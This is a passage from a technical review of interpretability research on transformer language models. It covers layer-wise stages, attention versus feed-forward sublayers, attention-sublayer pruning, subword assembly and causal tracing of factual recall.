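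The later arrangement fits the measured lengths better. In the 2024 text, the section on detokenization already reported that attention was ahead by this measure only in the first few layers. The section on feature engineering included no measurement of its own in which attention outweighed the feed-forward sublayers, and it cited earlier work in which the feed-forward sublayers of that region were important for recalling facts. The paper's own curves therefore give little support to the 2024 claim that the larger change shifts from attention to feed-forward sublayers at mid-depth.

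The revision also adds Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, for a total of 16 models. In all of them, the length of the feed-forward output rises towards the final layers. A new test, which runs each layer in a block of five consecutive layers twice, gives evidence for the sharpening stage. When the block came from the upper half of the stack, the final prediction became more certain than in the unmodified model, and repeating layers at 80 to 90 percent of depth also improved benchmark results. The test repeated the attention and feed-forward sublayers together, so it doesn't show which one does the sharpening.

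Both versions state that the boundaries are approximate and that several stages can occur at the same depth. The stages also describe averages over many tokens, and a particular token may not follow them.

### A sharper change in Llama

Csordás and colleagues found a much more abrupt change in Llama 3.1 70B when they gave it ten problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems. They chose mathematics because earlier studies had found that removing layers reduces performance most on mathematics, which suggests that it depends on many sequential steps.

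The size of both sublayers' outputs relative to the residual stream stayed roughly steady through the first half of the stack, then dropped sharply near the middle, with attention dropping more. The outputs grew again in the last few layers. Llama 3.1 8B and 405B gave similar curves.

This drop is compatible with the gentler curve from the smaller models, because the two teams divided by different quantities. In an invented example, each sublayer's output before the midpoint is 30 percent as long as the stream it joins. After the midpoint, attention's output falls to 5 percent and the feed-forward output to 15 percent. The feed-forward norm share then rises from about 50 to 75 percent, although the feed-forward sublayer changes the stream only half as much as before. If both outputs had fallen to 10 percent, the ratio between them would hardly have changed. A ratio of the two outputs can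 therefore miss a large change that affects both, and the feed-forward share can grow solely because attention's output shrinks.

The outputs changed direction at the same depth. In the first layer, their cosine similarity with the stream was near zero, which fits the idea that this layer mainly brings in information from neighbouring tokens. The similarity was mostly positive for a short stretch after that, then mostly negative for the rest of the first half, which suggests that the layers with negative values removed some of what the stream held. The sign switched around the middle, and later layers mostly strengthened what was already there.

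To see whether later layers used what earlier ones had written, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each layer above it changed its contribution:

```
effect of skipping layer s on layer l = ‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖
```

Here c is the vector that layer l normally adds to the stream (its attention and feed-forward outputs together), and c′ is the vector it adds when the model skips layer s. They recorded the largest effect at any position in any prompt, to avoid missing a layer that matters only occasionally.

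Skipping a layer in the first half often greatly changed what later layers contributed, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on them. Yet the final prediction suffered about as much in either case. The layers in the second half thus seem to make separate corrections to the prediction, all of which matter, rather than build on each other's results.

Part of this follows from the drop in length. If a layer adds a vector only 5 percent as long as the stream, skipping it hardly changes the next layer's input, so the next layer's output usually changes little too. The lengths and the skipping test are therefore not fully independent evidence for a break in the middle. The equal damage to the prediction is more informative, because the lengths don't predict it.

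In another version of the test, the researchers skipped a layer only up to a randomly chosen position in the text and measured the effects on later positions. Skipping a layer in the upper half had almost no effect on those positions, except for a few layers near the top. Some decline is unavoidable because no attention sublayer sits above the top layer to carry its output to later positions, but this doesn't explain why the effect already fades at half depth, with dozens of layers remaining.

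This result shows that later tokens make little use of what the upper layers computed at earlier positions. It doesn't prove that attention stops reading the context halfway up the network. Attention in the upper layers could still read what the lower layers wrote at those positions, since the residual stream keeps it. Corrupting the earlier tokens directly at each depth tests that possibility better.

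With the logit lens, the final prediction starts to appear near the same midpoint. After that, the decoded distribution moves quickly towards the final one, and the five most likely tokens at each depth increasingly match the final five. The results also held for Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 70B, although all its layers affected later tokens somewhat more.

The Qwen 3 models fit the pattern less well. Their later layers' share of the changes to the residual stream was steadier, especially in the 14-billion-parameter model. The 32-billion-parameter model was the only one whose early layers changed the stream less than its late ones. Those early layers also seemed to make little use of what other layers had computed at previous positions. The model began to combine information from earlier tokens only around layer 40 of 64, and a single layer appeared to do most of the combining.

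### Do problems with more steps use more layers?

If early layers collect information and later layers work through the problem, a longer problem should require more of the later layers. Within one forward pass, a layer can use an intermediate result only if a lower layer has already computed it. For example, a model that adds 4 + 7 + 2 + 5 from left to right would not need the 5 until it had computed 13.

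Csordás and colleagues tested this by replacing one token's residual stream at a chosen depth with an average vector, which carried no information about the particular problem, and checking whether the answer changed. In arithmetic problems, all the numbers mattered about equally until the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, and replacing them after that had little effect, so the later numbers did not stay important for longer. The pattern was less clear for questions that join two facts, but the upper half again showed no sign of a second step. The Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, but later steps did not use deeper layers in those models either.

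For a broader test, the team computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by how much each layer matters:

```
depth score = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)
```

Here e(l) is the importance of layer l for later positions. If layers 1, 2 and 3 had importances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the score would be 1.5, and moving importance towards the top layer would raise it. The researchers compared the score across questions that require different numbers of linked facts, from the MQuAKE dataset, and across competition problems of different difficulty, from the MATH dataset. With 20 examples at each level, the score did not rise with either the number of facts or the difficulty.

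A flat score on 20 examples could hide a small effect, and measuring a layer's importance for later positions misses work that affects only the current prediction. Still, the result goes against the idea that these models reserve their upper layers for the later steps of a problem. The paper acknowledges that the result does not explain how the models solve such problems. Training may also matter, because small models that the team trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more depth for later steps.

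A deeper model might use its extra layers for new kinds of computation, or it might spread similar work over more layers. To test this, one study trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B and measured how well each layer of the smaller model predicted each layer of the larger one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the larger model seems to spread similar work over more layers. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but it gives some support to the usual practice of describing stages by percentage of depth.

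### Compression in between

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano et al., 2025) proposes a different division of the stack, based on effective rank, into mixing, compression and refinement phases. In the early layers, attention spreads broadly over the tokens and mixes their information. In the middle layers, attention sinks take up much of the attention, so less information moves between positions, and the vectors vary mainly along a few directions. In the late layers, the vectors become more equal in length again, and heads that focus sharply on particular positions make selective changes. Massive activations appear at the start of the compression phase and disappear at its end.

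Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also prove how strongly a single very long token vector lowers effective rank. The main idea fits in one line. Put the token vectors into a matrix, and let M be the length of the long one and S the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The matrix has a strength of at least M along the long vector's own direction, so its first singular value is at least M, and

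```
σ₁² / Σσᵢ²  ≥  M² / (M² + S)
```

With one vector of length 1,000 and 99 vectors of length 10, the right-hand side is 99 percent. Low effective rank in the middle layers may therefore be very weak evidence of what happens to the words of the prompt.

The third phase is harder to reconcile with the two-stage account than the second, because in this theory attention mixes information between tokens, then largely pauses, and then resumes more selectively near the top layers. Late heads like those that carried a country's name to the last position of GPT-2 small would fit this theory well.

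*Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) reports the same three phases in an ordinary transformer, including a sudden rise in the entropy of attention weights near the top. Higher entropy means the weights are spread more evenly than in the previous phase, but the heads can still be sharply focused. For example, a head that puts 99 percent of its weight on the first token has an entropy of about 0.06, while a head that divides its weight equally among three words is still quite selective and has an entropy of 1.1. The same experiments included models with gated attention, in which a learned gate can reduce a head's output. Those models had much weaker sinks and no clear valley in effective rank, so compression doesn't seem to be a necessary stage in every transformer.

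In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Moshe Eliasof ran 14 models from four families on 12 sets of multiple-choice questions and measured the two sublayers separately at the point of greatest compression. For each prompt and layer, Eliasof subtracted the average token vector and computed the covariance between every pair of token positions. The effective rank of the resulting matrix depends on squared singular values, so it gives strong directions more weight than the entropy version described earlier. For singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1, this effective rank is 1.2, while the entropy version is 2.2.

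This effective rank was lowest between the two ends of the stack in 99.97 percent of 19,880 combinations of prompt and model. The minimum could be far from the middle. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was at about 11 percent of depth, while answers decoded from intermediate layers were most accurate at about 74 percent. An interior minimum was less common when the vectors were normalised in other ways, appearing in 86 percent of cases when the average vector was not subtracted.

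The separate measurements cover Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three of the question sets. At the bottleneck, adding attention's output raised the effective rank by an average of 5.4% (95% confidence interval 1.3% to 10.6%). Adding the feed-forward output then lowered it by an average of 6.6% (1.7% to 12.9%). Both the rise and the fall occurred in all six combinations of model and question set.

At this depth, then, the feed-forward sublayer compressed the representation and attention had the opposite effect. One might expect the reverse, since attention averages vectors from different positions and can make them more alike. The result also contrasts with the earlier finding that feed-forward sublayers mostly add directions in models that take images, though that study used different measures and covered more than one depth.

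The reported averages cover only the bottleneck, so they cannot show whether the sublayer that changes the representation more differs between early and late layers. Pythia's percentages could also change if the two sublayer outputs were added in the opposite order, because its sublayers run in parallel and the stream "after attention but before the feed-forward sublayer" exists only in the calculation. Qwen's sublayers run in sequence, and the agreement between the two models makes it less likely that the signs of the percentages come from the order chosen for Pythia.

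It is also unclear whether the bottleneck is a distinct step in answering the question. When Eliasof changed the instruction from choosing an answer to only inspecting the options, the compressed region barely moved. Keeping only the strongest quarter of the token directions at the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, but random changes of the same size often lowered it by a similar amount. The targeted change lowered accuracy more than every random one in only 2 of 12 settings. It does seem clear that training produces the bottleneck. In Pythia-410M, the effective rank was nearly flat across the layers before training, and the dip appeared and deepened during training.

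### Two stages or a gradual shift?

Two stages are too few to describe whole layers. The first layer differs from the others in nearly every measurement, and the last few often do too, because they change the stream more and contain suppression neurons. Between these ends, there is good evidence for one important change near the middle of the stack. In Llama, outputs begin to strengthen the stream there, and layers largely stop affecting later tokens. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, feed-forward sublayers become specialized there. The minimum in effective rank is separate from this change, since it comes far too early in Qwen2.5-7B.

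The balance between the sublayers shifts less dramatically. In the smaller models, it moves gradually from attention towards the feed-forward sublayers, and attention changes the stream more only in the very first layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, the balance probably moves faster around mid-depth, because attention's effect drops more than that of the feed-forward sublayers. The feed-forward sublayers also change the stream less in the second half than in the first, except in the last few layers, so the curves are better described as a decline in attention's effect than as the feed-forward sublayers taking over.

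An engineer could assume little of this about a new model. Qwen 3 32B, for example, also has layers near the top that hardly affect later tokens, but it combines information across positions mainly in its upper half. Under the two-stage account, reading should already be finished there.

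## When does a model stop needing its earlier tokens?

When asked for a country's capital, three 32-layer language models no longer needed their earlier tokens from about layer 20 to 25 onwards. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found this by corrupting the vectors at all earlier positions, at one layer after another, and checking whether the models still gave the right answer. On other tasks, some of the same models needed those vectors almost until the last layer.

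### Four ways to interfere

The experiments used four changes, none of which involved retraining. Here xᵢ is the residual stream at an earlier position i, and k is the layer at which the change starts:

```
noise:     xᵢ at layer k             becomes  a scrambled vector of the same length
freezing:  xᵢ in all layers above k  becomes  xᵢ at layer k
swapping:  x of "Italy" at layer k   becomes  x of "France" at layer k
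skipping:  all layers above k run without their attention sublayers
```

The noise either shuffled the entries of each vector or replaced them with random ones, rescaled to the original length. The vector at the last position stayed intact, and the layers above k ran as usual. If the model still gives the same answer, the last position must already hold most of the information needed for it.

Freezing is a much milder change. The vectors at earlier positions stop developing at layer k, but "Italy" is still in them, and attention in layer 30 can still copy it to the last position. A model that tolerates freezing needs no further processing of its earlier tokens, but it may go on reading them in every layer up to the top. (The finding by Csordás and colleagues that layers in the upper half hardly affect later tokens has the same limit.)

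Swapping tests whether the answer still depends on one word. If the answer changes to "Paris", some layer above k must have taken the country from that word's position. If it stays "Rome", later layers may still be getting the country from another token. Noise rules out this possibility because it corrupts every earlier position at once.

But noise also corrupts the attention sink, so heads that normally write almost nothing would add random vectors to the last position. An answer that survives noise is therefore good evidence that the model no longer needs the context, but a wrong answer may only be due to those added vectors. Skipping attention has the problems of zero-ablating many sublayers at once, and it also removes whatever attention does with the last position's own vector.

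### From capitals to summaries

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B on three text tasks. For sums with single digits they used Llemma 7B, which is specialised for mathematics, because the other models did very badly. The table gives the approximate depth from which each change no longer hurt performance relative to the intact model.

| Task | Freezing | Noise | Skipping attention |
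|---|---|---|---|
| 194 questions about capitals | 50% | 70% | Similar to noise |
| 1,320 sums with two or three terms | 50% | 90% | Chance level throughout |
| 1,000 questions about a paragraph (SQuAD) | Llama 2: 60%; Yi: 78%; Mistral: 94% | Llama 2: 80%; Yi and Mistral never fully recovered | Similar to noise |
| Summaries of 100 news articles | Llama 2: 65%; Yi: top layers; Mistral stayed slightly worse | Llama 2 and Mistral stayed clearly worse | Similar to noise |

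On capitals, accuracy was close to chance below a certain layer and rose steeply above it. That layer ranged from 8 (freezing Llama 2) to 25 (shuffling Yi's vectors). The swap also had a clear threshold in each model, about two thirds of the way up the layers. Below it, replacing "Italy" with "France" still changed the answer to "Paris", so these models were still reading the country name more than halfway up. If reading is a first stage, it takes up most of the layers even on this very easy task.

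SQuAD questions ask for a phrase from a given paragraph, so the answer is among the earlier tokens. Llama 2 recovered from every change, and slightly beat its intact score when the change came late enough. Yi tolerated freezing from layer 25, but did not tolerate noise at any layer. Mistral matched its intact score only when freezing began at layer 30 of 32. All three models have 32 layers and similar numbers of parameters, so neither the task nor the size of the model is enough to predict when a model stops needing its earlier tokens.

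The results for summaries are harder to interpret, partly because there were only 100 articles. According to the paper's text, Yi recovered fully in the top layers under every change, but according to a caption, no model withstood the noise. Llama 2 and Mistral clearly did not. Different sentences of a summary draw on different parts of the article, so it would be surprising if the model could stop reading the article early for each word it wrote.

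On the sums, Llemma needed no further processing of the numbers after layer 16, but replacing them with noise still hurt its performance until about 90 percent of depth. Freezing alone would have wrongly suggested that the model stopped reading the numbers at the midpoint.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that skipping attention ruined the sums because every token of a sum is critical, so the model has to use attention throughout. This doesn't quite fit their noise results. Llemma could do without the numbers in the top tenth of its layers, so losing access to them there can't have ruined its answers. Perhaps the model needs some late heads to transform the last position's own vector, or perhaps the missing attention outputs pushed the residual stream outside its normal range. The noise results are therefore better evidence of late reading on this task than the skipping results.

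### Deleting attention sublayers

These models are several generations old. Other researchers have tested more models, including newer ones. They delete attention sublayers from trained models to reduce the computing resources needed to run them, and measure how much accuracy remains.

He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, scored each sublayer by how far it turned the residual stream:

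```
importance of attention    = 1 − cos(h, h + a)
importance of feed-forward = 1 − cos(h + a, h + a + m)
```

They then deleted the sublayers with the lowest scores all at once, without retraining. The score is only a rule for choosing what to delete, and not a very reliable guide to what matters. In the earlier two-dimensional example, it would be 0.019 for attention and 0.003 for the feed-forward sublayer, although the feed-forward output was three times as long. What counts as evidence is the accuracy that remains. The table shows it as an average over eight benchmarks, or four for the Llama 3 models, with the number of deleted sublayers in the column headings:

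| Model (layers) | Intact | 8 feed-forward | 8 attention | Half of all attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (32) | 70.3 | 53.4 | 69.8 | not reported |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 68.2 | 61.9 | 68.1 | 64.9 |
| Llama 2 70B (80) | 73.9 | 72.5 | 73.7 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 67.6 | not reported | 67.4 | 55.4 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 75.1 | not reported | 75.1 | 73.3 |

Deleting eight attention sublayers lowered performance by half a point or less, whereas deleting eight feed-forward sublayers lowered Mistral's by almost 17 points. The low scores were mostly in the deeper layers, apart from the last few, so the method deleted upper attention sublayers first and moved downwards. This supports the claim that attention layers read the input first. But the method deleted feed-forward sublayers in much the same order, so the scores don't show that feed-forward sublayers take over from attention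 in the upper half.

Accuracy can drop suddenly as more attention sublayers are removed. Llama 3 8B scored 63.9 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 12 of its 32 attention sublayers removed. It scored 38.2 percent with 16 removed and 23.0 percent with 20 removed, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Either the method had started removing sublayers that the model needed, or the remaining sublayers had been compensating for the removed ones until too few were left.

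He and colleagues also scored training checkpoints of another model, MAP-Neo 7B, and found attention less important than the feed-forward sublayers at every one. They concluded that the redundancy of attention is inherent. However, the first checkpoint came after 500 billion tokens, so training could already have produced the pattern. The 2026 revision of their paper, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, adds that deleting feed-forward sublayers badly impairs a model's ability to distinguish between tokens.

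*Attention Is All You Need but You Don't Need All of It*, also from 2024, gives a similar estimate for Llama 2 13B. Removing a third of the model's attention sublayers lowered average benchmark performance by 0.9 percent.

The pattern is weaker in newer models. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, applied the same selection method to five models and eight datasets. They deleted up to 16 attention sublayers one at a time. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions with four options each, accuracy in percent was:

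| Model (layers) | Intact | 8 deleted | 12 deleted | 16 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 76.3 | 74.2 | 71.5 | 61.4 |
| Mistral 7B (32) | 80.9 | 79.8 | 76.1 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 81.5 | 80.6 | 78.1 | 56.4 |
| Qwen 3 4B (36) | 80.5 | 73.5 | 63.5 | 54.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B (36) | 83.5 | 77.8 | 63.2 | 57.6 |

The Qwen models lost 17 and 20 points when 12 sublayers were removed, while the others lost at most 5, even though 12 is a smaller share of Qwen's layers. In Llama and Mistral, the early attention sublayers generally had higher importance scores than the later ones, but in Qwen only the first one clearly stood out. This agrees with the finding that Qwen 3 32B combines information from earlier tokens unusually late.

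The drop in accuracy also depends on the task. Removing 16 attention sublayers lowered Llama 3 8B's score by 25 points on ARC Easy but only 1.4 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Removing the same number from Mistral lowered its BoolQ score from 83.6 to 50.1 percent. A claim such as "a third of the attention is redundant" therefore needs to specify the model and the task.

A model can also keep its accuracy while changing how it uses its input. Tropeano and colleagues estimated which words mattered most to each answer by removing words from the prompt. As they deleted more attention sublayers, the pruned and intact models generally agreed less on these words. For Llama and Mistral, confidence also became a worse guide to accuracy. Some of this may be measurement noise. On BoolQ, Llama 3 8B's accuracy stayed at 82 percent, while its average loss of confidence after removing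 a question's most important words went from 0.38 in the intact model to 0.09 with one sublayer deleted and 0.34 with four deleted.

### Tasks that need late attention

Most of these results come from multiple-choice benchmarks. Models seem to tolerate the loss of attention less well when they have to write out a solution. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), Qwen3 8B wrote out solutions to GSM8K mathematics problems with one attention head at a time removed from its final layer. Most heads made little difference, but without certain ones accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points.

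Attention can't act any later than this, so the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that late attention is dispensable. The last layer may be a special case, since *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* reports that it changes the vectors more than any other layer in two Llama 2 models. Small errors also add up in a long answer. If a missing head caused a 1 percent chance of a mistake at each token, a 100-token solution would have no mistakes only 37 percent of the time. We also can't tell from the drop in accuracy what the heads were copying, or whether they were copying from other tokens.

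Search models need attention because they turn a whole document into a single vector, which a search engine can compare with the vector of a query. According to *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025), models that take this vector from the last token can no longer separate relevant from irrelevant documents when they lose attention sublayers, but they mostly can when they lose feed-forward sublayers. One of these models, E5-Mistral, is a version of Mistral 7B, which lost only half a point without eight of its attention sublayers. Models that average the vectors of all tokens are less affected by losing attention sublayers, presumably because no single position has to collect the whole text. Even in E5-Mistral, the later attention sublayers were more redundant than the earlier ones.

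In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) tested which layers need to read other tokens when a model recites memorised text. They bypassed attention in one layer at a time by making every position attend only to itself. The layer could still transform each position's own vector but could not copy anything from other tokens, so this tests reading more specifically than deleting attention altogether. They used six GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters. For each family, they took 15,000 training passages that most of that family's models could recite, gave the models the openings, and checked whether the models still continued them word for word.

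Bypassing attention in early layers ruined both recitation and general performance. With attention bypassed in layer 8 of 24, GPT-Neo 1.3B soon began to repeat the word "valley". Bypassing attention in the last quarter of the layers sharply reduced recitation but barely changed benchmark scores. The effect was weaker in larger models.

Menta and colleagues conclude that late attention mainly serves memorisation and that the earlier layers are crucial for reasoning. In support, they report that a late bypass did less damage to the "reasoning" tasks, ARC Easy and PIQA, than to the "language understanding" tasks, HellaSwag and LAMBADA. This argument depends on the labels, but ARC Easy and PIQA test school science and everyday physical knowledge, much of which a model can recall. LAMBADA asks for the last word of passages in which that word depends on the wider context. The results fit at least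 as well with a simpler explanation, that late attention matters when the exact next word depends on the earlier text, as it does in recitation. Neither explanation is secure, because in some cases the bypass improved LAMBADA scores.

Their mathematics points to a problem that affects every test in which researchers damage one depth after another. With αᵢ for the weight the last position n gives to position i, and leaving out the value and output matrices, the bypass changes the output of attention by

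```
xₙ − Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ = Σᵢ≠ₙ αᵢ(xₙ − xᵢ)
```

The length of this change is at most (1 − αₙ)M, where M is the largest distance between the last position's vector and any other. If the feed-forward sublayer is roughly linear with matrix W, it can enlarge the change by a factor of up to 1 + ‖W‖. The next layer can enlarge it again, so early changes have more layers in which to grow. The bound shows only that this growth is possible, but it offers a reason why early damage might be worse even if attention read the same amount in every layer.

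The bypass isn't neutral either, because it makes a head that normally puts most of its weight on a sink write its own position's value vector at full strength. Menta et al. chose this method because, they report, replacing attention's output with zero makes a model generate gibberish. He et al. did that in eight layers of Llama and Mistral models with almost no loss, so the problem may be limited to older or smaller models, or to certain layers.

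### What the first layers read

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) suspected that a transformer's lowest layers mostly process nearby tokens, and that higher layers process the wider context. They tested this directly in one post of *Fact Finding*, a series by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. They ran a model on passages from the Pile, then on only the last one, five or ten tokens of the same passages, and compared the final token's residual stream between the full and truncated runs at every layer. They subtracted the average stream first, because a large component common to all tokens would make any two vectors look similar.

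With five tokens of context, the cosine similarity was much higher in the early layers than in later ones, falling gradually until about layer 10 and then levelling off. Even in the lowest layers it was below 1, so some information from further back was already present. Squaring the similarity gives a rough estimate of the fraction of information the two runs shared. If the stream held 100 independent pieces of information, a similarity of 0.9 would mean that the runs shared about 81 of them.

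Each layer adds only a little to the stream, so the current token's own embedding could keep the similarity high in the early layers regardless of what attention was reading. To check this, the team compared the five-token results with those for the current token alone. Five tokens gave a much higher similarity, even just after the first layer, so nearby tokens had already made a difference by then. This agrees with what Lad and colleagues inferred about early layers from attention weights, but doesn't depend on those weights.

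The type of token also mattered. After the first layer, the representations of ordinary words and word fragments were almost the same with ten tokens of context as with the whole passage, while those of punctuation marks and common words such as "of" differed more. The model probably has to combine word fragments with their neighbours before it can process them further. A comma's meaning is clear from the start, and its representation may begin to summarise the clause immediately. Full stops and line breaks can also act as attention sinks in one run but not the other, which would lower the similarity for reasons largely unrelated to how the model reads the input.

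The levelling-off after layer 10 suggests that most of the distant context that changes the stream has arrived by then. This is compatible with the swap between "Italy" and "France" still working much deeper in other models, because cosine similarity reflects the bulk of the stream and one country's name may be a very small part of it.

### How much of the reading claim is left?

The claim that attention layers read the input first is fairly accurate on average, but it is much weaker as an account of when reading ends. Many Llama and Mistral models can lose a quarter of their attention sublayers, mostly from the upper half, and still choose the right answer almost as often. But the last position may still need to attend to a particular word two thirds of the way up the layers when the answer is a capital city, and nearly at the top when it is a sum or a phrase from a paragraph. Engineers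 who want to skip attention in the upper layers of a new model would have to test this on the intended task, preferably with a test that requires written answers.

Even if a model can do without its late attention, that also doesn't show that the late feed-forward sublayers reason. Lv and colleagues found a GPT-2 head that had learned to map countries to capitals. Suppose a head in layer 20 similarly delivers "Rome" to the last position instead of "Italy". Noise, freezing and swapping above that layer would leave the answer intact, and skipping the attention there might too, but the feed-forward sublayers above would have had nothing left to work out.

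## In what order do the sublayers act in tasks that have been traced?

When GPT-2 XL and GPT-J recall a fact, the feed-forward sublayers usually make their main contribution before attention retrieves the answer, which is the reverse of the two-stage account. In simple sums, attention acts first and the feed-forward sublayers follow, which matches the account. Attention also acts first when a model joins the pieces of a word, but both steps are mostly finished within the first third of the layers.

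Researchers found these orders by changing the outputs of individual sublayers at individual positions in the text. Position matters as much as depth, because feed-forward sublayers can add facts at a name's position while attention is still moving information about the question to the last position.

### Joining the pieces of a word

A tokenizer may split a word into pieces, such as "ta" and "ble", which the model must then combine to recover the word's meaning. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Benzi Busigin and Yuval Pinter traced how Llama 2 7B does this. They used English words that the model can also represent as a single token, and ran each word both whole and artificially split. Near the top of the stack, they measured the cosine similarity between the vector at the split word's last piece and the vector of the whole word. They call this similarity canonicity, and a value near 1 means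 the model has rebuilt the word.

Canonicity predicts the model's behaviour well. For the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top next-token prediction matched its prediction for the whole word 78 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the lowest fifth. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 predicted continuations such as "technology", but when it was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", presumably because it treated the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

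To separate the two sublayers, the researchers paired splits that the model rebuilt well with splits that it rebuilt badly. Some pairs share their last piece, like "po-or" (canonicity 0.91) and "err-or" (0.48). Both runs start with the same vector for "or" at the last position, so only attention can introduce the difference. Other pairs share their first piece, like "fo-lder" (0.94) and "fo-od" (0.51). Attention reads the same earlier piece in both runs, so the difference must come from what the model does with the last piece.

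The researchers copied one sublayer's output at the last position from the good run into the bad one and measured how far the bad run moved towards the good run's word. In the second of the 32 layers, copying attention's output moved the bad run 53 percent of the way for pairs like "poor" and "error", but 1 percent for pairs like "folder" and "food". Copying the same layer's feed-forward output moved it 53 percent of the way for pairs like "folder" and "food". For pairs like "poor" and "error", copying the output of any single feed-forward sublayer moved it at most 28 percent of the way. Each figure is an average over more than 6,000 pairs.

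The attention patch changed the model's predictions as well as its vectors. It raised agreement with the whole word's top prediction from 3.5 to 27.6 percent, while a patch from an unrelated word raised it to 3.9 percent. The effect seems fairly specific to word pieces. The same patch between phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" moved the vector 6 percent of the way, compared with 51 percent for split words on the same measure.

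Attention supplies only a weak signal of the whole word. Three heads produce most of its effect, and the vectors they write point only very slightly towards the whole word's embedding (the mean cosine similarity is 0.05). The feed-forward sublayer combines this signal with the piece already at the last position. When Busigin and Pinter scaled that sublayer's output from zero to its normal strength, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They take this as evidence against a simple lookup, which would make the word appear suddenly at some threshold. Zeroing the first layer's feed-forward output did about as much damage as zeroing this one, so feed-forward sublayers matter in this task as early as the first layer.

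On its own, the result for the second layer of Llama 2 does little to test the two-stage account, because every layer of that model runs attention first by design. The comparison across 12 models from eight families is a better test. The researchers patched the residual stream at the first piece from good runs into bad ones to find the layers where attention still depends on that piece. They also patched feed-forward outputs from bad runs into good ones to find the layers where those outputs matter most. The effect of the feed-forward outputs always peaked while attention was reading the first piece or just afterwards.

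The number of layers this takes seems to depend on how the model represents word order. Rotary encoding makes attention scores depend directly on the distance between two tokens. Learned absolute encoding adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. ALiBi lowers attention scores as the distance between tokens grows. The table shows the layer, counted from zero, by which the last position held enough information to move a failed run at least 80 percent of the way.

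| Model (layers) | Encoding | Two pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B (28) | Rotary | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B (32) | Rotary | 2 | 5 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | Rotary | 3 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B (30) | ALiBi | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-2 XL (48) | Learned absolute | 7 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B (32) | Learned absolute | 10 | 14 |

For two pieces, all six rotary models in the study reached that point by layer 3, while the five with learned absolute positions needed 5 to 10 layers. In those five, attention's reading and the feed-forward work together span roughly layers 5 to 12. Busigin and Pinter suggest, but haven't tested, that a rotary model can pick out the preceding token immediately, while the others must first identify it. Differences in size, tokenizer and training data don't explain the split. GPT-J and GPT-Neo 1.3B share a tokenizer and a training collection but fall into different groups.

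The sublayers also alternate when a model processes longer words. In a five-piece word, the middle positions pick up information about the first piece and pass it on, each about one layer later than the position before it. Corrupting all the middle positions together lowered canonicity by up to 21 percent. Even so, Llama 2 needed only until layer 6 to process six-piece words.

The experiment covers only words that also exist as a single token. Rare words and most proper names don't, so a model always has to assemble them from several tokens. The same mechanism plausibly handles them, but they have no whole-word vector to compare with.

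### Recalling a fact

The best-known evidence on factual recall comes from causal tracing, a form of activation patching that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied to GPT-2 XL. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", to which the answer is "Seattle". They ran it once normally and once with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle". Then they repeated the noisy run with some of the original internal vectors put back:

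```
indirect effect = p(Seattle | noise, vector restored) − p(Seattle | noise)
```

If restoring a vector brings the answer back, that vector holds information about the fact, or at least about the subject.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs 1.6. Attention had more effect at the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward sublayers recall properties of the Space Needle at the last token of its name, and that attention in higher layers copies them to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer.

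Geva and colleagues tested this account in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with about 1,200 facts each, by blocking attention from the last position to different parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 percent. With "Beats Music is owned by", then, the last position first receives the information that the answer should be an owner, and receives the information about Beats Music some layers later.

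Meanwhile, the vector at the subject's position accumulates information about the subject. For Iron Man, decoding this vector in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL as if it were a final prediction gave "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". The researchers measured what share of the 50 top-scoring tokens, leaving out common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose with depth to nearly 50 percent. Zeroing ten consecutive early feed-forward sublayers at that position lowered this share by about 88 percent, while zeroing the attention sublayers instead lowered it by less than 30 percent.

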